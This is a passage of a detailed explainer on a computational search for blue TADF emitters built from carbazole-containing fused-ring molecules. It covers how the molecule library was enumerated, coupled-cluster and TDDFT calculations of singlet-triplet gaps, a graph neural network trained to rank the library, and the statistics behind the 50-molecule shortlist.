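The two sets of counts treat spiral molecules slightly differently, but at ten rings the test removes roughly half the shapes. Each extra ring multiplies the number of arrangements by nearly five. Tan counted 683,101 arrangements of 12 hexagons, which took an old desktop computer less than two hours. At the same rate of growth, 13 hexagons would have more than three million arrangements.

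### Nitrogen and five-membered rings

Carbazole and phenalenyl both have 13 ring atoms, but carbazole passes the test because one of its atoms is nitrogen. The nitrogen uses three of its five outer electrons to form single bonds, two to carbons and one to a hydrogen, and the other two form a lone pair. It therefore needs no double bond, and the 12 carbons form six double bonds, three in each benzene ring. If a carbon with one hydrogen replaced the nitrogen, the framework would fail because its 13 carbons could not all be paired.

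The program can therefore set aside each nitrogen of this kind and try to pair the other atoms. The nitrogen's position also matters. In the phenalenyl skeleton, a lone-pair nitrogen at the centre leaves a loop of 12 carbons, which pair up easily. A nitrogen at a corner of the triangle also leaves 12 carbons, but seven are one colour and five the other, so they cannot all pair up and the structure fails.

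Nitrogen behaves differently in pyridine, a six-membered ring of five carbons and one nitrogen. The nitrogen's lone pair points away from the ring, and the atom contributes one electron to the ring's double bonds, so it must share a double bond with a neighboring atom, as a carbon does. The glossary in Nagoya University's release describes the Cz-PAH family as hexagons of carbon and hydrogen with carbazole units built in. This suggests that the library uses only the carbazole kind of nitrogen, although it does not rule out the pyridine kind.

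Pentagons do not fit on a honeycomb grid, so a program that includes them needs another way to represent molecules. The usual choice is a graph, in which points represent atoms and lines represent bonds. Hakai, Fujimoto, Yamaguchi and Yanai had already worked on a graph-based generator, which Nagoya University's *In-silico 探索を使って近赤外蛍光分子を開発* (2024) describes. The generator fuses two rings by rearranging the points and lines of their graphs, and repeats this until the framework is complete.

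That earlier search was for molecules that emit near-infrared light. The team started from perylene, a five-ring hydrocarbon, and added two boron atoms and two thiophene rings, which contain sulfur. The generator found 2,477 structures that fitted this design. The team calculated the excited states of all of them, shortlisted ten and synthesised one, which emitted at 724 nanometres with a PLQY of 40%. The 2026 generator may be a development of this program, but neither of the 2026 releases mentions a connection.

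### An unexplained reduction

The conditions in the releases alone cannot reduce the library to 19,518 molecules. Fusing a carbazole to an outer edge of any of the 16,025 ten-ring hydrocarbons in the table gives a 13-ring molecule that contains a carbazole. This molecule also passes the pairing test, because the hydrocarbon keeps its pairs and the other ten carbons of the carbazole form five more.

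A benzene ring in carbazole has three free sides, and fusing through each one gives a different molecule. That makes about 48,000 molecules, even counting only one attachment point on each hydrocarbon. Some would be too crowded to lie flat, but other attachment points and frameworks with several five-membered rings would add many more.

The team must therefore have applied at least one further rule. The Japanese release ends its list of conditions with など ("among others"). The extra rule may have been a fixed core, as in the 2024 search, or a restriction on the molecules' shape or symmetry.

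Nagoya University says the library systematically lists the structures that meet the conditions within a chemically defined range, not all organic molecules. This is a reasonable kind of completeness, but without the missing rules, an outsider cannot reproduce the library or tell which 13-ring carbazoles it omits.

### Why an existing database would not do

Larger collections of fused-ring molecules were already available, the best known from the COMPAS project at the Technion in Israel. *COMPAS-2* (Mayo Yanes, Chakraborty and Gershoni-Poranne, 2024) combined 11 kinds of ring, some containing boron, nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur, into 524,392 molecules, about 27 times as many as in the Cz-PAH library.

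Their program selects up to ten rings at random and joins them one by one. At each step it tries the next ring on every available bond, checks that the results are chemically valid and removes duplicates. It then continues with a randomly chosen result. After 600,000 runs, the program compared the finished molecules by a standard text identifier, which is the same however someone draws the molecule, and deleted repeats.

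COMPAS-2 is therefore a random sample and may miss good molecules that its own rules allow. Those rules also exclude indolocarbazole, the central unit of earlier boron-free emitters. Mayo Yanes and colleagues allowed only carbon atoms on a bond that two rings share, and they let no atom belong to more than two rings. In indolocarbazole, the nitrogen lies on a bond that two five-membered rings share, and the carbon at the other end of that bond belongs to three rings.

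The Nagoya and Kyushu team needed their own library because they wanted 13-ring carbazoles without boron, which the project's other datasets do not contain. COMPAS-1 contains hydrocarbons with up to 11 rings, and COMPAS-3 adds about 40,000 more compact hydrocarbons, according to *Molecular Quantum Chemical Data Sets and Databases for Machine Learning Potentials* (2024). *COMPAS-4* replaces pairs of carbon atoms in hydrocarbons with boron and nitrogen.

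### What the rules gain and exclude

Leaving out boron keeps the number of molecules manageable. A single nitrogen atom can replace a carbon in naphthalene at three distinct positions, but one boron and one nitrogen can replace two carbons in 23 ways. If any number of carbon pairs can become boron–nitrogen pairs, there are 2,285 possible molecules. Chakraborty and colleagues repeated this count for 77 hydrocarbons with at most seven rings and found 7.45 trillion possible molecules.

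A complete list also reduces the influence of chemists' habits. Nagoya University notes that chemists have made many fused-ring molecules containing elements other than carbon, but mostly with those elements in positions that were convenient for synthesis. A complete list also includes molecules with those elements in less convenient positions. A generative model, by contrast, is not guaranteed to propose every candidate.

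The pairing test, however, is a weak check on whether a molecule is stable or possible to make. A carbazole fused to a straight row of ten benzene rings would pass, although such long rows are extremely reactive. Passing also doesn't guarantee a workable three-dimensional shape. The team later managed to prepare shapes for only 17,433 of the 18,518 molecules outside its training sample. It considered stability and ease of synthesis separately when choosing which molecules to make.

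The drawback of banning other elements is that it excludes boron emitters such as DABNA-1, as well as DiKTa, which contains oxygen. *Hetero-polycyclic aromatic systems* (Chakraborty, Mayo Yanes and Gershoni-Poranne, 2024) gives some idea of how much different elements can widen the range of orbital energies. The HOMO energy lies between −7 and −6 eV in the hydrocarbons of COMPAS-1, but between −8 and −4.5 eV in COMPAS-2, which has more varied rings. The width of the LUMO range grows even more, from about 1 eV to 3.7 eV, and boron is most common in the molecules with the lowest LUMOs.

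Part of that extra range comes from nitrogen, which the Cz-PAH library keeps, so the comparison overstates the loss. The comparison also concerns orbital energies, which are only indirectly related to ΔEST. Still, leaving out boron removed one of the most effective ways to lower the LUMO.

The limit of 13 rings is harder to justify from the releases. Nagoya University's English release mentions it only in defining the search. The search excluded frameworks with 12 or 14 rings, which might have a smaller ΔEST or be easier to make. It also excluded frameworks with four- or seven-membered rings.

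### Side groups

Neither release says whether the team varied the side groups, the smaller pieces chemists attach around the edge of a framework. The library probably contains bare frameworks with hydrogen atoms around the edge. A single methyl group could replace any of the 20 hydrogens on an unsymmetrical framework, giving 20 different molecules, so including even these variants would make the library about twenty times larger.

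Side groups can strongly affect how a real emitter behaves. Nagoya University notes that larger fused-ring frameworks are generally less soluble, and chemists often attach bulky groups to help such molecules dissolve and to keep them apart in a film. A group that draws electrons can also broaden the emission, as the strong acceptor did in Wang and colleagues' emitter.

The rule allowing only carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen would still permit many common side groups, including methyl and tert-butyl. If Cz-PAH-1 and Cz-PAH-2 carry groups that their library versions lacked, the computer ranked slightly different molecules from the ones the chemists made. Simple hydrocarbon groups would probably have little effect on colour and ΔEST.

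## Calculating the properties of 1,000 molecules

To choose among 19,518 molecules, the team needed to know the energy of the light each would emit and its ΔEST. Calculating both for the whole library would have taken too much computation, so the team drew 1,000 molecules at random. According to the Japanese release from 名古屋大学 (Nagoya University), the team calculated emission energy by time-dependent density functional theory (TDDFT) and ΔEST by a more computationally demanding method, spin-component-scaled second-order coupled cluster (SCS-CC2). Both calculations finished for 944 molecules, about 5% of the library.

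### What the two methods calculate

A 13-ring molecule has around 300 electrons. They repel one another, so the motion of each depends on the positions of all the others, and no computer can solve that problem exactly. Calculations usually start with the Hartree–Fock method, which treats each electron as if it were subject only to the average repulsion of the rest. In reality, electrons also avoid one another from moment to moment, an effect called correlation, which lowers their energy.

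Density functional theory works with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. In principle, the density determines the energy exactly, including correlation, but nobody knows the exact formula. Chemists therefore use approximations called functionals, such as B3LYP and PBE0. Many functionals take part of their exchange energy from Hartree–Fock theory (20% in B3LYP and 25% in PBE0).

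TDDFT extends the method to excited states by calculating how the density responds to a weak oscillating electric field. The frequencies at which the response becomes very large give the excitation energies. In practice, the program describes an excited state as a mixture of single excitations, each of which moves one electron from a filled orbital to an empty one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spin-Adapted Spin-Flip Tamm-Dancoff Approximation (XSF-TDA) for Singlet-Triplet Gaps* that standard TDDFT does not explicitly describe double excitations, in which two electrons move at once.

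Coupled-cluster theory includes them. It builds the wavefunction, Ψ, from the Hartree–Fock arrangement of electrons, Φ:

Ψ = e^(T₁ + T₂) Φ

T₁ moves one electron to an empty orbital and T₂ moves two. Expanding the exponential as a series also gives products such as T₂ × T₂, which move two separate pairs of electrons. The full version, CCSD, solves for the single and double excitations together. CC2 treats the singles in full but approximates the doubles, so it needs less computation.

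"Spin-component-scaled" refers to a correction that weights the correlation between electrons according to their spins. *Mind the gaps* (Froitzheim, Hättig and Mewes, 2025) gives the standard factors as 33% for electrons of the same spin and 120% for electrons of opposite spin. The program then calculates ΔEST as the difference in energy between the lowest singlet and the lowest triplet.

### Why TDDFT makes the gap too large

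If exciting a molecule only moved one electron from the HOMO to the LUMO, the singlet-triplet gap would be twice the exchange energy. A real singlet has less energy than this predicts because other arrangements of the electrons mix into it. Zhao and colleagues use a second-order formula in which an arrangement that couples to the singlet with strength V, and lies higher in energy by D, lowers the singlet by about V²/D. If V is 0.5 eV and D is 5 eV, for example, the singlet drops by 0.05 eV. A handful of such arrangements could remove most of a 0.3 eV gap.

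In a multiple-resonance molecule, the two unpaired electrons sit mostly on neighbouring atoms. The molecule's other electrons can shift slightly so that spin-up and spin-down alternate from atom to atom. This shift lowers the energy of a singlet, whose unpaired electrons have opposite spins, more than that of a triplet, whose unpaired electrons have parallel spins. The shift requires a second electron to move along with the first, so a method limited to single excitations leaves it out and overestimates the singlet's energy.

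In *Modeling of Multiresonant Thermally Activated Delayed Fluorescence Emitters*, Hall, Sancho-García and colleagues (2022) checked the explanation by removing the double excitations from coupled-cluster calculations on DABNA-1, DOBNA and DiKTa. The calculated singlet-triplet gaps rose above 1.36 eV, compared with at most 0.27 eV with SCS-CC2 and about 0.18 eV in experiments. The triplet energies hardly changed, so nearly all of the error came from the singlet energies.

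Choosing another functional does not solve the problem. Hall and colleagues found that lowering the share of Hartree–Fock exchange reduced the error from 0.42 eV, with a functional that has 54%, to 0.29 eV with B3LYP. A functional with no Hartree–Fock exchange gives about the right gap for DABNA-1 but the wrong kind of excited state. B3LYP also came close to the measured gap for two emitters with extra carbazole groups, but it did so by predicting that the electron moves to a distant part of the molecule, whereas experiments and SCS-CC2 both have it moving between adjacent atoms.

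### Tests against measured gaps

Hall and colleagues compared the methods with experiment for 35 multiple-resonance emitters. The measured energies came from the peaks of the fluorescence and phosphorescence spectra, mostly in frozen toluene. These are the average errors, in electronvolts:

| Method | ΔEST | Lowest singlet | Lowest triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCS-CC2 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| TDDFT with B3LYP | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
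| TDDFT with PBE0 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| TDDFT with M06-2X | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| TDDFT with CAM-B3LYP | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| TDDFT with LC-ωPBE | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.33 |

An error of 0.04 eV in the gap changes the exponential factor in the RISC rate almost fivefold, and an error of 0.29 eV changes it about 80,000-fold, enough to make a good TADF emitter look useless.

SCS-CC2 puts the singlet and triplet energies each about half an electronvolt too high, partly because these calculations use the shape of the unexcited molecule. It is no better than TDDFT at the individual energies, but its two errors cancel when the program subtracts one energy from the other. With B3LYP, the triplet is nearly right and the singlet is not, so the singlet's error remains in the difference.

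Zhao and colleagues repeated the TDDFT calculations on the same 35 emitters with three functionals and found average errors of 0.28 to 0.79 eV. For each functional, the mean signed error equaled the mean absolute error, so none of the functionals underestimated any molecule's gap. The SCS-CC2 errors fall on both sides of zero, and the largest is 0.11 eV.

An error of 0.04 eV is still sizeable for ranking these emitters, because their SCS-CC2 gaps range only from 0.01 to 0.28 eV. Across all 35 emitters, the calculated gaps account for 53% of the variation in the measured ones, compared with 72% for the emitters that contain boron. The method can therefore separate molecules with small gaps from those with large ones, but it will often put molecules with similar gaps in the wrong order.

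The 35 emitters also contain either boron or carbonyl groups, which the Cz-PAH family lacks. The method probably still works for Cz-PAHs, because double excitations matter for the same reason in any molecule whose HOMO and LUMO sit on alternating atoms. But it was less accurate for the carbonyl emitters, so its accuracy can vary between families. Hall and colleagues link the poorer results to polarity, saying that carbonyl emitters respond more strongly to their surroundings, while the calculations modeled each molecule in a vacuum.

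The releases do not specify the functional, the basis set (the simple mathematical functions from which a program builds orbitals), or whether the calculations included a solvent. The basis set may matter little for ΔEST. Hall and colleagues found that a larger one left the gaps of DABNA-1 and DOBNA unchanged and improved DiKTa's by 0.02 eV. Froitzheim and colleagues found a bigger effect, about 0.05 eV, but mainly in flexible donor–acceptor emitters.

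The choice of functional matters more, because the team relied on TDDFT to predict colour. An error of 0.1 eV would move a 460-nanometre blue to 478 nanometres. But the order of the energies is more important than their absolute values for picking out blue candidates, and TDDFT predicts the order fairly well. Among the boron emitters, B3LYP accounted for 80% of the variation in the measured singlet energies and PBE0 for 92%. SCS-CC2 reached 98%, so the team gave up some accuracy by using TDDFT.

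It probably did so to save time. An emission energy properly refers to the molecule after it has relaxed into its excited-state shape, and finding that shape means repeating the calculation many times as the atoms move. Froitzheim and colleagues thought this would take too much computation with second-order methods for the emitters they studied, so they used shapes from a less demanding method.

### What the calculations cost

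The work in a CC2 calculation grows roughly as N⁵, where N is the number of basis functions, which is roughly proportional to the number of atoms. Doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the work by 2⁵, or 32. For CCSD, which grows as N⁶, the factor is 64. A simplified version of CC2 that drops same-spin correlation can scale as N⁴, a factor of 16, but it greatly overestimated DiKTa's gap in tests by Hall and colleagues.

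A 13-ring framework in the library can have up to 53 ring atoms. One with 52 has four times as many as carbazole, so its calculation takes about 4⁵, or 1,024, times as long. This is manageable for one molecule, and Hall and colleagues ran calculations on emitters with more than 100 atoms, but it is difficult to do 19,518 times.

The releases give no timings, but published figures for the less computationally demanding method give a rough sense of scale. *Validation of Semi-Empirical xTB Methods for High-Throughput Screening of TADF Emitters* (Tchapet Njafa, Kameni Tcheuffa and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one conventional TDDFT calculation takes about 50 CPU hours. SPIE's *Computers design next-generation OLED molecules* describes an earlier screening that needed about 40 hours of density functional calculation per molecule. At 50 hours each, the Cz-PAH library would take nearly a million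 CPU hours, or 111 years on a single processor core.

If SCS-CC2 needed ten times as long, or 500 hours per molecule, 1,000 cores running continuously would take three weeks to process the sample and more than 13 months to process the whole library. A national supercomputer could do the larger job, but few chemistry groups could justify using one that way for a single search. The team had time at Japan's Research Center for Computational Science from April 2024 to March 2026, although the Japanese release gives no figure for how much of it this project used. However long each calculation took, sampling cut the number of molecules to about a twentieth.

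Tchapet Njafa and colleagues tested much faster semi-empirical methods, which replace many of the hardest integrals with fitted approximations. Their excited-state step takes 11 to 33 seconds, but the predicted gaps differed from 312 measured gaps by an average of about 0.17 eV, as large as the entire gap of DABNA-1.

A stronger alternative is ΔDFT, which solves for the excited state separately and lets all the orbitals readjust to it. *Orbital-optimized density functional calculations of excited electronic states* (2026), a review, reports that one form of it predicts the gaps of 35 multiple-resonance emitters to within chemical accuracy, about 0.04 eV. The best version Zhao and colleagues list has an average error of 0.029 eV, slightly less than SCS-CC2's. Froitzheim and colleagues tested 27 TADF emitters, most of them donor–acceptor molecules, and found ΔDFT about 100 times faster than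 equally accurate second-order calculations.

At that ratio, running ΔDFT on all 19,518 molecules would take about as much computing time as 195 SCS-CC2 calculations, a fifth of the number the team ran. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the second-order calculations in that comparison included a solvent model that typically takes five to ten rounds to converge. Without it, ΔDFT might be only 10 to 20 times faster, and the whole library would take about as much computing time as 1,000 to 2,000 SCS-CC2 calculations. SCS-CC2 has the longer record with multiple-resonance emitters and was a reasonable choice, but the team might still have been able to calculate every gap accurately with a faster method.

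### What a random sample gives

A random sample resembles the library it comes from. If 10% of the molecules in the library had a gap below some value, then about 8% to 12% of the molecules would in 19 out of 20 samples of 1,000. The same holds for colour, shape and every other property, including ones nobody thought to check. If chemists had picked the sample by hand, they would have favoured familiar frameworks, and a network trained on it could have failed on unfamiliar ones without anyone noticing.

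However, most of the calculations in a random sample are for unsuitable molecules. The team was looking for molecules with blue emission and an unusually small gap, which are rare. A random 1,000 would include two or three of the library's 50 best molecules on average, with a 7% chance of including none. The network therefore had the fewest examples of the kind of molecule for which its predictions mattered most.

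The team could have calculated the properties of a few hundred randomly chosen molecules and used the results to choose the rest. This approach is called active learning, and the Japanese release lists it among the team's plans. The team could also have screened the library with a faster method and used SCS-CC2 only for the molecules that method predicted would emit blue light. Either approach would have given more information about good candidates for the same amount of computation, but would have represented the whole library less accurately.

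### The 56 molecules without results

The releases don't explain why 56 of the 1,000 calculations are missing. The missing molecules could hardly distort the averages. If their ΔEST were 0.2 eV smaller than that of the rest, the sample mean would be off by about 0.01 eV. But the search is for exceptional molecules, and the sample should contain only two or three top candidates. The missing 56 could include one of them.

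The most likely explanation is that nearly all of the 56 missing molecules lacked a usable shape. The team could not prepare shapes for 5.9% of the molecules outside the sample, and a similar failure rate within it would account for the 5.6% that are missing. If so, the loss does little harm to the predictions, because the network learned from molecules with workable shapes and the team applied it only to others like them. But the search would still have missed any good candidates among the molecules with crowded or awkward frameworks.

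Some calculations may instead have failed because coupled-cluster programs work poorly when no single arrangement of the electrons dominates, as in very long straight rows of benzene rings. Such molecules usually absorb and emit at long wavelengths, so losing them would matter little to a search for blue emitters. Bias would be a concern only if the calculations had tended to fail for blue molecules with small gaps, and nothing in the releases suggests that they did.

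### Calculated values as training data

The researchers trained the neural network on these 944 calculated results, so they didn't need to make any of the molecules first. Because the network learned to reproduce the SCS-CC2 values, it also learned any errors in them.

Scattered errors do limited damage because they partly average out over hundreds of examples. An error that is the same for every molecule does not average out, but it leaves their order unchanged. Errors that depend on the framework do more harm. For instance, if SCS-CC2 made the gap 0.05 eV too small whenever two nitrogen atoms sat close together, the network would learn to favour that arrangement.

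Checking the network against more calculations from the same method would not expose such an error. Sanyam, Das and Mondal (2025), in *Physics-guided machine learning of excited-state properties*, faced the same limit with a far larger set of about 39,000 molecules. Their gaps came from CIS(D), another method that approximates double excitations. For molecules with positive gaps, the model reproduced the CIS(D) values with an average error of 0.07 eV. Because that comparison could not show whether CIS(D) itself was right, they also tested the model on 28 emitters with measured gaps, where the average error was 0.046 eV. The Nagoya and Kyushu releases describe no comparable test on known Cz-PAH emitters before the team chose which molecules to make.

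## How a neural network ranked the library and two molecules were chosen

The team used the 944 calculated molecules to train a graph neural network (GNN), a machine-learning model that represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and predicts its properties. The network could then quickly estimate emission energy and ΔEST for the rest of the library. *Graph Neural Network Prediction of Infrared Spectra of Interstellar Polycyclic Aromatic Hydrocarbons* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks were up to 10,000 times faster than quantum chemistry at a similar task, predicting how fused-ring hydrocarbons absorb infrared light.

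### From atoms and bonds to a prediction

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe a typical network step by step in *Interpretable Prediction of Aggregation-Induced Emission Molecules Based on Graph Neural Network* (2025). Their network predicts whether molecules glow more brightly or more dimly when they clump together, but the same steps work for other properties.

The program first turns the molecule into numbers. Each atom gets a list that includes its element, its charge, how many bonds and hydrogens it has, and whether it is part of an aromatic system. Each bond gets a shorter list that includes whether it is single, double or aromatic. For Cz-PAHs these lists contain little information, because nearly every atom is an aromatic carbon. The frameworks differ mainly in how the atoms connect.

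The network accounts for the connections between atoms through message passing, which updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours. Suppose each atom in carbazole starts with a single number, 1 for nitrogen and 0 for carbon, and in every round the network adds half the sum of the neighbours' numbers to each atom's own. After one round, the two carbons beside the nitrogen have 0.5. After two rounds, they have 1, the nitrogen has 1.5, and the four carbons two bonds away have 0.25. An atom's number now depends on how close it is to the nitrogen.

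A real network stores a long list of numbers for each atom or bond and uses adjustable weights instead of a fixed weight of one half. Each round also applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero, so the combined effect of two neighbours can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

After the last round, the program adds the lists together into one list for the whole molecule. This step, called pooling, gives the same result whatever order the atoms come in. A small conventional neural network then converts the pooled list into the predicted property.

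At first the weights are random and the predictions are useless. During training, the program repeatedly compares its predictions with the calculated values and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The researchers keep some molecules out of the training to test the network afterwards.

The number of rounds matters for multiple resonance because the spacing between two nitrogens helps determine whether they reinforce or cancel each other's effect on the orbitals. After ten rounds, an atom's numbers depend on everything within ten bonds, so the numbers of an atom halfway between two nitrogens can reflect their spacing when they are up to 20 bonds apart. The two ends of a long 13-ring framework can be farther apart than that. *Efficient Screening of Organic Singlet Fission Molecules Using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports the best predictions of the energy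 difference between HOMO and LUMO with ten rounds.

Neither press release gives the number of rounds in the Nagoya and Kyushu network, the length of its lists, or the features it started from. They also omit whether one network predicted both properties, how many molecules the team kept for testing, and whether a simpler model would have done as well.

It is also unclear whether the network used three-dimensional shapes. The glossary in the Japanese release from 名古屋大学 (Nagoya University) mentions only atoms and the bonds between them, which a program can read from a flat drawing. Yet the team applied the network only to molecules whose three-dimensional structures it could prepare. Some networks do need these structures, including one that Barneschi, Rotondi and Padula (2024) trained on about 40,000 molecules to predict the singlet-triplet gap from the coordinates of the atoms. The Nagoya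 and Kyushu network may work similarly, or the team may have wanted the shapes for its later calculations.

### What an R² of 0.76 means

On the test molecules, the network scored an R² of 0.80 for emission energy and 0.76 for ΔEST. The formula is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the calculated value for molecule i, ŷᵢ is the network's prediction and ȳ is the average of the calculated values. The top of the fraction adds up the network's squared errors. The bottom adds up the squared errors of someone who guesses the average every time. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

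Suppose three molecules have calculated gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 eV, and a model predicts 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35 eV. The model's squared errors add up to 0.005. Guessing the average of 0.3 eV for every molecule would give 0.02, so R² is 1 − 0.005/0.02 = 0.75. The model still puts the molecules in the right order, which is what matters for a ranking.

Dividing both sums by the number of molecules turns the fraction into the mean squared error over the variance. For ΔEST this ratio is 0.24 and its square root is 0.49, so the network's typical error is about half the property's standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. For emission energy, the typical error is 0.45 standard deviations.

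The releases don't include either standard deviation, so readers can't use them alone to convert these errors into electronvolts. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.1 eV, the typical error would be 0.05 eV, similar to that of SCS-CC2. If the emission energies had a standard deviation of 0.3 eV, the typical error would be about 0.13 eV, enough to shift a predicted wavelength from 460 to 483 nanometres.

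The scores are also uncertain. If the team tested the network on a tenth of the 944 molecules, an R² of 0.76 has a 95% range of roughly 0.66 to 0.83. If they tested it on a fifth, the range is about 0.69 to 0.81. The difference between 0.76 and 0.80 is therefore too small to show that the network predicts colour better than it predicts ΔEST.

### How other models compare

Several groups have trained models to predict ΔEST for TADF emitters. Sanyam and colleagues used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. In *From orbital analysis to active learning*, Tchapet Njafa, Teguia Kouam and colleagues (2025) got their best results from support vector regression. *SOGCN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a graph network trained on published multiple-resonance emitters.

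| Study | Molecules | Source of the gaps | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya and Kyushu | 944 | SCS-CC2 | 0.76 | – |
| Sanyam and colleagues | 39,192 | CIS(D) | about 0.77 | 0.11 eV |
| Tchapet Njafa and colleagues | 747 | Semi-empirical calculation | 0.96 | 0.024 eV |
| Li and colleagues | 220 | Mostly experiments | – | 0.037 eV |

The Nagoya and Kyushu network did about as well as Sanyam and colleagues' model while using a fortieth of the data. But its task was easier in one respect, because its molecules all belong to one family. Sanyam and colleagues' set mixes many kinds of ring system, and more than two-fifths of its molecules have negative gaps, meaning the singlet is below the triplet.

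The score of 0.96 also comes from an easier task. Tchapet Njafa and colleagues' model used descriptions of each molecule's excited states, including how much the electron and hole overlap, which came from the same quick calculations as the gaps. Such a model can be accurate, but it can't rank a new molecule until someone runs a calculation on it.

R² also depends on how varied the molecules are. *Efficient Screening of Organic Singlet Fission Molecules Using Graph Neural Networks* reports an average error of 0.16 eV for the energy difference between HOMO and LUMO. An error of that size can still give a high R² in a very mixed collection of molecules with widely varying energies, but the same error in ΔEST would be too large to separate a good TADF emitter from a poor one. An R² of 0.76 is respectable for a network with fewer than a thousand examples from a single family.

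A different design might have used those examples better. Nikhitha R. and Mondal (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of TADF emitter properties using ω-machine learning*, used a neural network to correct the results of a fast semi-empirical calculation. The correction often varies less than the property itself, so a network can learn it from fewer molecules. The drawback is again the extra calculation for every candidate.

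### What a test within one library can show

The team drew the 944 molecules at random from the library, so the test molecules resemble the ones the network later ranked. The test therefore gives a fair estimate of the network's average accuracy on the library, but a much less reliable one for molecules outside it.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, measured how much worse a standard graph network predicts the formation energies of layered crystals when the test crystals differ from the training data. With randomly chosen test crystals, the typical error was 0.063 eV per atom. It rose to 0.120 when the test crystals had host structures absent from the training data, and to 0.378, six times the first figure, when they had more extreme energies than any in the training data. In that last test,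 R² fell only from 0.993 to 0.914, because the energies of the extreme crystals also varied more.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi reduced the largest error to 0.205 by feeding the output of networks trained on other data into a much simpler model. Wanjek (2026) reports in *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory* that Mizoguchi cautioned that AI still struggles with fundamentally different bonding and with elements scarce in its training data.

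Boron would be such an element for the Cz-PAH network, which was never given an example containing it, so nothing in the network's training determines what effect boron should have. Molecule size could also cause errors. Tang and colleagues' network worked best for hydrocarbons with 20 to 40 carbons and less well for larger ones, of which it had few examples. A network trained only on 13-ring molecules might do poorly on frameworks with nine or 17 rings.

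Even within one family of molecules, random testing can overstate a model's accuracy if near-copies of the same molecule end up in both the training and test sets. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *Prediction of Key Properties in Multiple Resonance Thermally Activated Delayed Fluorescence Materials* by limiting how similar the skeletons in the two sets could be. Near-copies were less of a problem in the Nagoya and Kyushu search because the molecules to be ranked also had near-copies in the training set.

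The molecules with the smallest gaps are a more serious worry for this search. Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, held back the molecules with the most unusual values of each property and trained models on the others. Even the best model's average error was three times as large for the unusual molecules as for ordinary ones. No model did well on HOMO energies, LUMO energies or the difference between them. Many models correctly placed the unusual molecules at the high or low end, but predicted values close to the edge of the training range.

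A random sample contains some extreme molecules, so the Cz-PAH network probably did not fail this badly. Such a failure also matters less for making a shortlist than for predicting exact values, because the extreme molecules still rank near the top, even if in the wrong order.

### From 18,518 molecules to 50

After the team drew 1,000 molecules, 18,518 remained without calculated values. It prepared three-dimensional structures for 17,433 of these and ran the network on them. The team then took the 50 molecules with the smallest predicted gaps among those it expected to emit blue light. The releases don't give the cutoff between blue and other colours.

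The predictions also showed that molecules with small gaps were more common towards the blue end of the library. The Japanese release presents this trend as a guide for choosing materials and designing new ones. The trend was lucky for the team, because if small gaps had been more common among red emitters, selecting for blue would have removed many of the best candidates.

Neither release explains the trend. The library's reddest molecules may contain long straight rows of benzene rings, and their excitation may stay mostly in those rows. In a row made only of carbon and hydrogen, the HOMO and the LUMO lie on the same atoms to the same degree, so they overlap strongly and the singlet-triplet gap is large. In tetracene, which has four rings in a row, the gap is more than 1 eV. The bluer molecules might have shorter rows and be more strongly affected by nitrogen.

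The trend is useful, but it isn't a rule for finding TADF emitters. Most of the diindolocarbazoles that Wang and colleagues described are blue and have gaps above 0.29 eV. The team also didn't need a neural network to find the trend. With 944 molecules, the standard error of a correlation is only about 0.03, so any trend large enough to matter in practice should already have been visible in the calculated values.

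### How much better the ranking was than a random sample

The network's main contribution was to let the team look beyond the sample. As an idealised example of how much this could help, suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the best molecule is the one whose gap is furthest below the average.

Without the network, the team could have picked the best of its 944 calculated molecules. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far from the average the most extreme of n normal values lies, in standard deviations:

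(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 944 molecules the answer is 3.2. Fifty more random calculations would have raised it by less than 0.02.

With the network, the team can limit its calculations to the 50 molecules with the best predictions. These are the top 0.29% of 17,433, and the top 0.29% of a normal distribution averages 3.07 standard deviations from the mean. But with an R² of 0.76, the standard deviation of the predictions is only √0.76, or 0.87, times that of the true values. The true gaps of the 50 molecules therefore average 3.07 × 0.87, or about 2.7, standard deviations below the mean.

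Some of the 50 will be better than predicted, because their true values scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.49. A table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) puts the highest and lowest of 50 normal values 4.5 standard deviations apart on average, so the best lies about 2.25 from the middle. Since 2.25 × 0.49 is 1.1, the best of the 50 should be about 2.7 + 1.1, or 3.8, standard deviations from the mean.

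This estimate is slightly too low because it treats all 50 molecules as if they had the same prediction. A few have much better predictions than the rest, and the best molecule is more likely to be one of those. *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics* (Nagaraja and David, 1994) gives the theory for this kind of selection. Accounting for the spread of predictions raises the estimate from 3.8 to nearly 4.0. The best of all 17,433 molecules would lie at 3.99 on average, so the search would lose almost nothing by calculating only 50.

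Joshi and Nagaraja (1995), in *Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants of subsets of order statistics*, show how to choose a shortlist length so that the best member of the shortlist is close to the best overall. Under the assumptions used here, a shortlist of 10 would include the best molecule about two times in three, one of 50 about nine times in ten, and one of 200 almost always, so 50 was a sensible number.

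The improvement over the random sample is about 0.75 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 0.1 eV, the gap shrinks by 0.075 eV, and the exponential factor in the RISC rate rises about 18-fold. That increase could determine whether a molecule is worth making, because slow RISC is the main weakness of this family of emitters.

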